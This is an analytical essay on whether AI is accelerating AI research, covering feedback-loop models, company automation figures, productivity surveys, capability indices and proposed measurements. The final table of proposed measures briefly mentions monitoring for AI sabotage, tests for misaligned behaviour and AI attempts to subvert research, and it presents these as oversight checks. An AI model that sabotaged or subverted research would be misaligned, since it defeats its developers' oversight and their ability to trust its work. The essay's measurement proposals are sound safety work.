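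Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the usual time to deal with each new capability.

A rising growth rate doesn't mean that a singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, with the rate continuing to rise by 10 percentage points each month. After a year the measure is about 310 times its starting level. Its growth rate never stops rising, but the measure stays finite on every date.

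Some measures of AI progress can reach infinity without much happening. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. If it was only tested on a narrow set of tasks, people could still be better at other things.

According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord that July, Ord also thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem doesn't establish this, since it rules out only the mathematical singularity and is compatible with almost any speed short of that.

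Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because later returns could be higher or lower. An r above 1 in recent data is some evidence for a singularity, but we would also want to know how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times. If a laboratory's generation time fell from a year to a month, outsiders would have far less time to examine each system before it helped build the next.

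## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these figures have risen steeply. They measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much researchers get done, and how fast AI improves. The rise doesn't by itself prove that the feedback loop has started.

The first can rise a lot without much effect on the other two. Suppose engineers write as much code as before, and AI adds four lines of little value for each of theirs. AI then writes 80 per cent of the code, but research goes no faster.

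Even useful code may save little time. In this invented project, AI writes 80 per cent of the code almost instantly.

| | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2 | 0.4 |
| Checking the AI's code | 0 | 0.4 |
| Choosing problems and judging results | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8.8 |

A researcher who does one project at a time would finish about 14 per cent more projects a year. If better software accounts for half the growth in AI capabilities and more computing power for the rest, capabilities would grow only about 7 per cent faster. The researcher could gain more by starting other projects while the experiments ran, but only if the laboratory had spare chips.

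### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is auto-generated. Its leaders have cited 90 per cent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

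The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote four-fifths of that, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Most of Claude's code therefore seems to have added to what people were already producing. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value.

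In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

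"Leads" somewhat overstates Claude's role, since a person still sets the task. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is probably too large to come only from the way the work was rated, but I wouldn't read much into a change of a few points.

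In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of their own.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a workday to the total. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

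### Are researchers getting more done?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so we can infer little about 2026 from the slowdown, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic still based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6's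 research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already outgrown most of the company's tests of autonomy.

"More productive" is also ambiguous. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, METR economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguish between the gain on tasks people did before, the gain on tasks they do now, and the gain in value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to get rid of a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. That's a huge gain on the task, but nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

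#### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

AI does best when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

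Anthropic warns that this isn't a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will be much more useful in an untouched orchard than in one where people have picked for years. Frontier training programs are like the second orchard, because engineers have been improving them for years.

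Agents have also done well on the real research problem of whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

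AI does less well when nobody has set the goal. In its June report, Anthropic wrote that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. A useful test would be to give agents the question from an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the results, because they could assess the research itself as well as whether the code worked.

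Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 per cent. This comparison favoured the models because it used only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

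OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates on researchers' requests generally rose between January and July 2026, but Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. Success rates are hard to interpret because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. OpenAI's figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could well include much of the most open-ended research.

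### Is AI itself improving faster?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, AI systems should eventually improve faster too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of this. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score.

The index began to rise faster in about April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has since grown about 90 per cent faster than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Automated research is unlikely to be the main cause, because the acceleration began ten months before Claude Code came out, when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Growth has been fairly steady since. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Over much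 the same period, AI took over most of the coding at the leading companies.

On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about 7 points. If efficiency normally triples in a year, doubling the pace of software progress would add another 7 points a year, taking the total from about 15 to 22, which would be hard to miss after a year. A 20 per cent speed-up would add only about 1.4 points a year, which would be harder to notice because two successive Claude models can differ by a point. The steady trend is therefore good evidence against a doubling that has lasted a year, but almost no evidence against a modest speed-up.

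The index also lags behind the research. Work that agents did in August 2026 affects the index only after somebody has used that work to train and release a model, and safety pauses delayed some training that summer. Changes in computing power make the index even harder to interpret. Todd suggests that one unusually good result on agentic tasks might have come from an increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

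Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own work. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. That finding does not rule out a 50 per cent speed-up, which would still matter a great deal.

Anthropic's June report gives a more dramatic picture, based on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. But METR could say only that the length for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. The measure has therefore become less useful as AI has begun to do more of the research.

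#### What would a fourfold gain do?

Even if Anthropic's researchers were four times as productive, the overall pace of progress might not double. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough.

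If the pace of progress rises as a constant power of researchers' speed, a true fourfold gain in their speed would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. The capability index should show a 1.8-fold speedup within a year or so, but might not show a 1.3-fold one. Redwood's author doubts that the gain was fourfold, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were. The same survey answer can therefore imply very different rates of progress, depending on how far chips and experiments hold researchers back.

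### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop and ask whether it is strong enough for acceleration to continue without more researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. Estimates of r usually describe what would happen after full automation, but this test also applies while people still do much of the work.

The loop has three links, and its strength is the product of the three:

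1. **Software to capability.** A 1 per cent improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index. This comes from the relation between training compute and scores, on the assumption that better software has the same effect as more compute.
2. **Capability to research effort.** A more capable model gets more research done. There is almost no direct evidence on how much.
3. **Research effort to software.** Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1 per cent more effort seems to support software that is about 1 per cent better.

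They can't measure the second link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. For a 1 per cent improvement in software to lead to another 1 per cent, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching to it made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

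They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

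A feedback loop below the threshold still adds to each improvement in software. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent and so on, eventually totalling about 2.3 per cent. On these numbers, the feedback couldn't keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

#### How much weight can the estimate bear?

In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The calibration combines a productivity figure for Mythos Preview with a benchmark score for a different model. It also treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort, though research also needs chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, and the inputs can replace each other to a moderate degree (σ = 1), a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold.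 That is about 3 per cent a point, far below the threshold.

Other assumptions have the opposite effect. Published estimates of software efficiency growth vary widely, and a higher rate makes the third link stronger. The table shows how the threshold changes with that rate if research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
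|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The highest of these estimates, which covers the whole process of developing a model, would put the threshold below the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If their figure were right, the loop would already be self-sustaining, but it is probably too high.

An average over 16 points also hides any change along the way. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, each of those six would have brought a gain of almost 18 per cent, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the second link is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding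 agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much the company wants to use agents, but the share may still be small if it started out tiny.

Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite this calibration, so their statement isn't independent support for it.

#### Spurts and narrow gains

Passing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts will eventually limit the gains, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, further optimization can at most double its speed.

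The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics, but slowly at those that need experience of the world or good taste. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it could in principle speed up without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that helped with everything else.

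### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is now central to AI development, but he doesn't expect it to cause a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each generation brings larger gains than the last and nothing is lost. He expects losses at every stage, so that progress will in hindsight look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

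His first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and in the later stages of training most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. During his doctorate, people were very excited about "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

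Lambert also expects each additional agent to help less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot by running three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest the same solutions. Finally, a laboratory's leaders decide who gets its chips. They might let agents spend a million dollars a day on small improvements, but Lambert doubts they would hand over billions of dollars of computing power for agents to use on their own.

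The first reason fits the evidence best, since Claude is much better at pursuing a fixed goal than at choosing one. The argument about 300 tasks is weaker because it assumes a person has to think of the tasks. If AI systems became good at choosing research problems, they could direct other agents, although the coordination limits Trammell describes might still constrain them. The third reason is a choice companies make, and competition could change it.

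Lambert's prediction of a straight line also depends on what goes on the vertical axis. The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, but its rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold annual increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). Lambert could therefore be right about the straight line even if AI changes very quickly.

### What should the laboratories measure?

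*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The public has to rely on what AI companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would fill some of the gaps.

| Question | Proposed measures |
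|---|---|
| How much of the work does AI do? | Its use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers; how laboratories divide their compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |
| How much does it help? | Tests on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys |
| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result |
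| Can people still oversee the research? | Trials of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; rates of defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

Only the fall in compute tracks the pace of progress directly. The other measures have to be interpreted carefully, because compute's share of spending, for example, could rise either because AI is replacing researchers or because experiments have become larger. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. Companies could report the commercially sensitive ones to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

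Cunningham and colleagues most want three measurements to test for a self-sustaining acceleration: how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories; how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research; and what share of technical advances AI produces. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a fourth, how much of each improvement carries over to the next system.

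Randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose would give the best evidence on bottlenecks, but they are expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If most of them said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute, the same would probably be true of agents that do more of the researchers' work.
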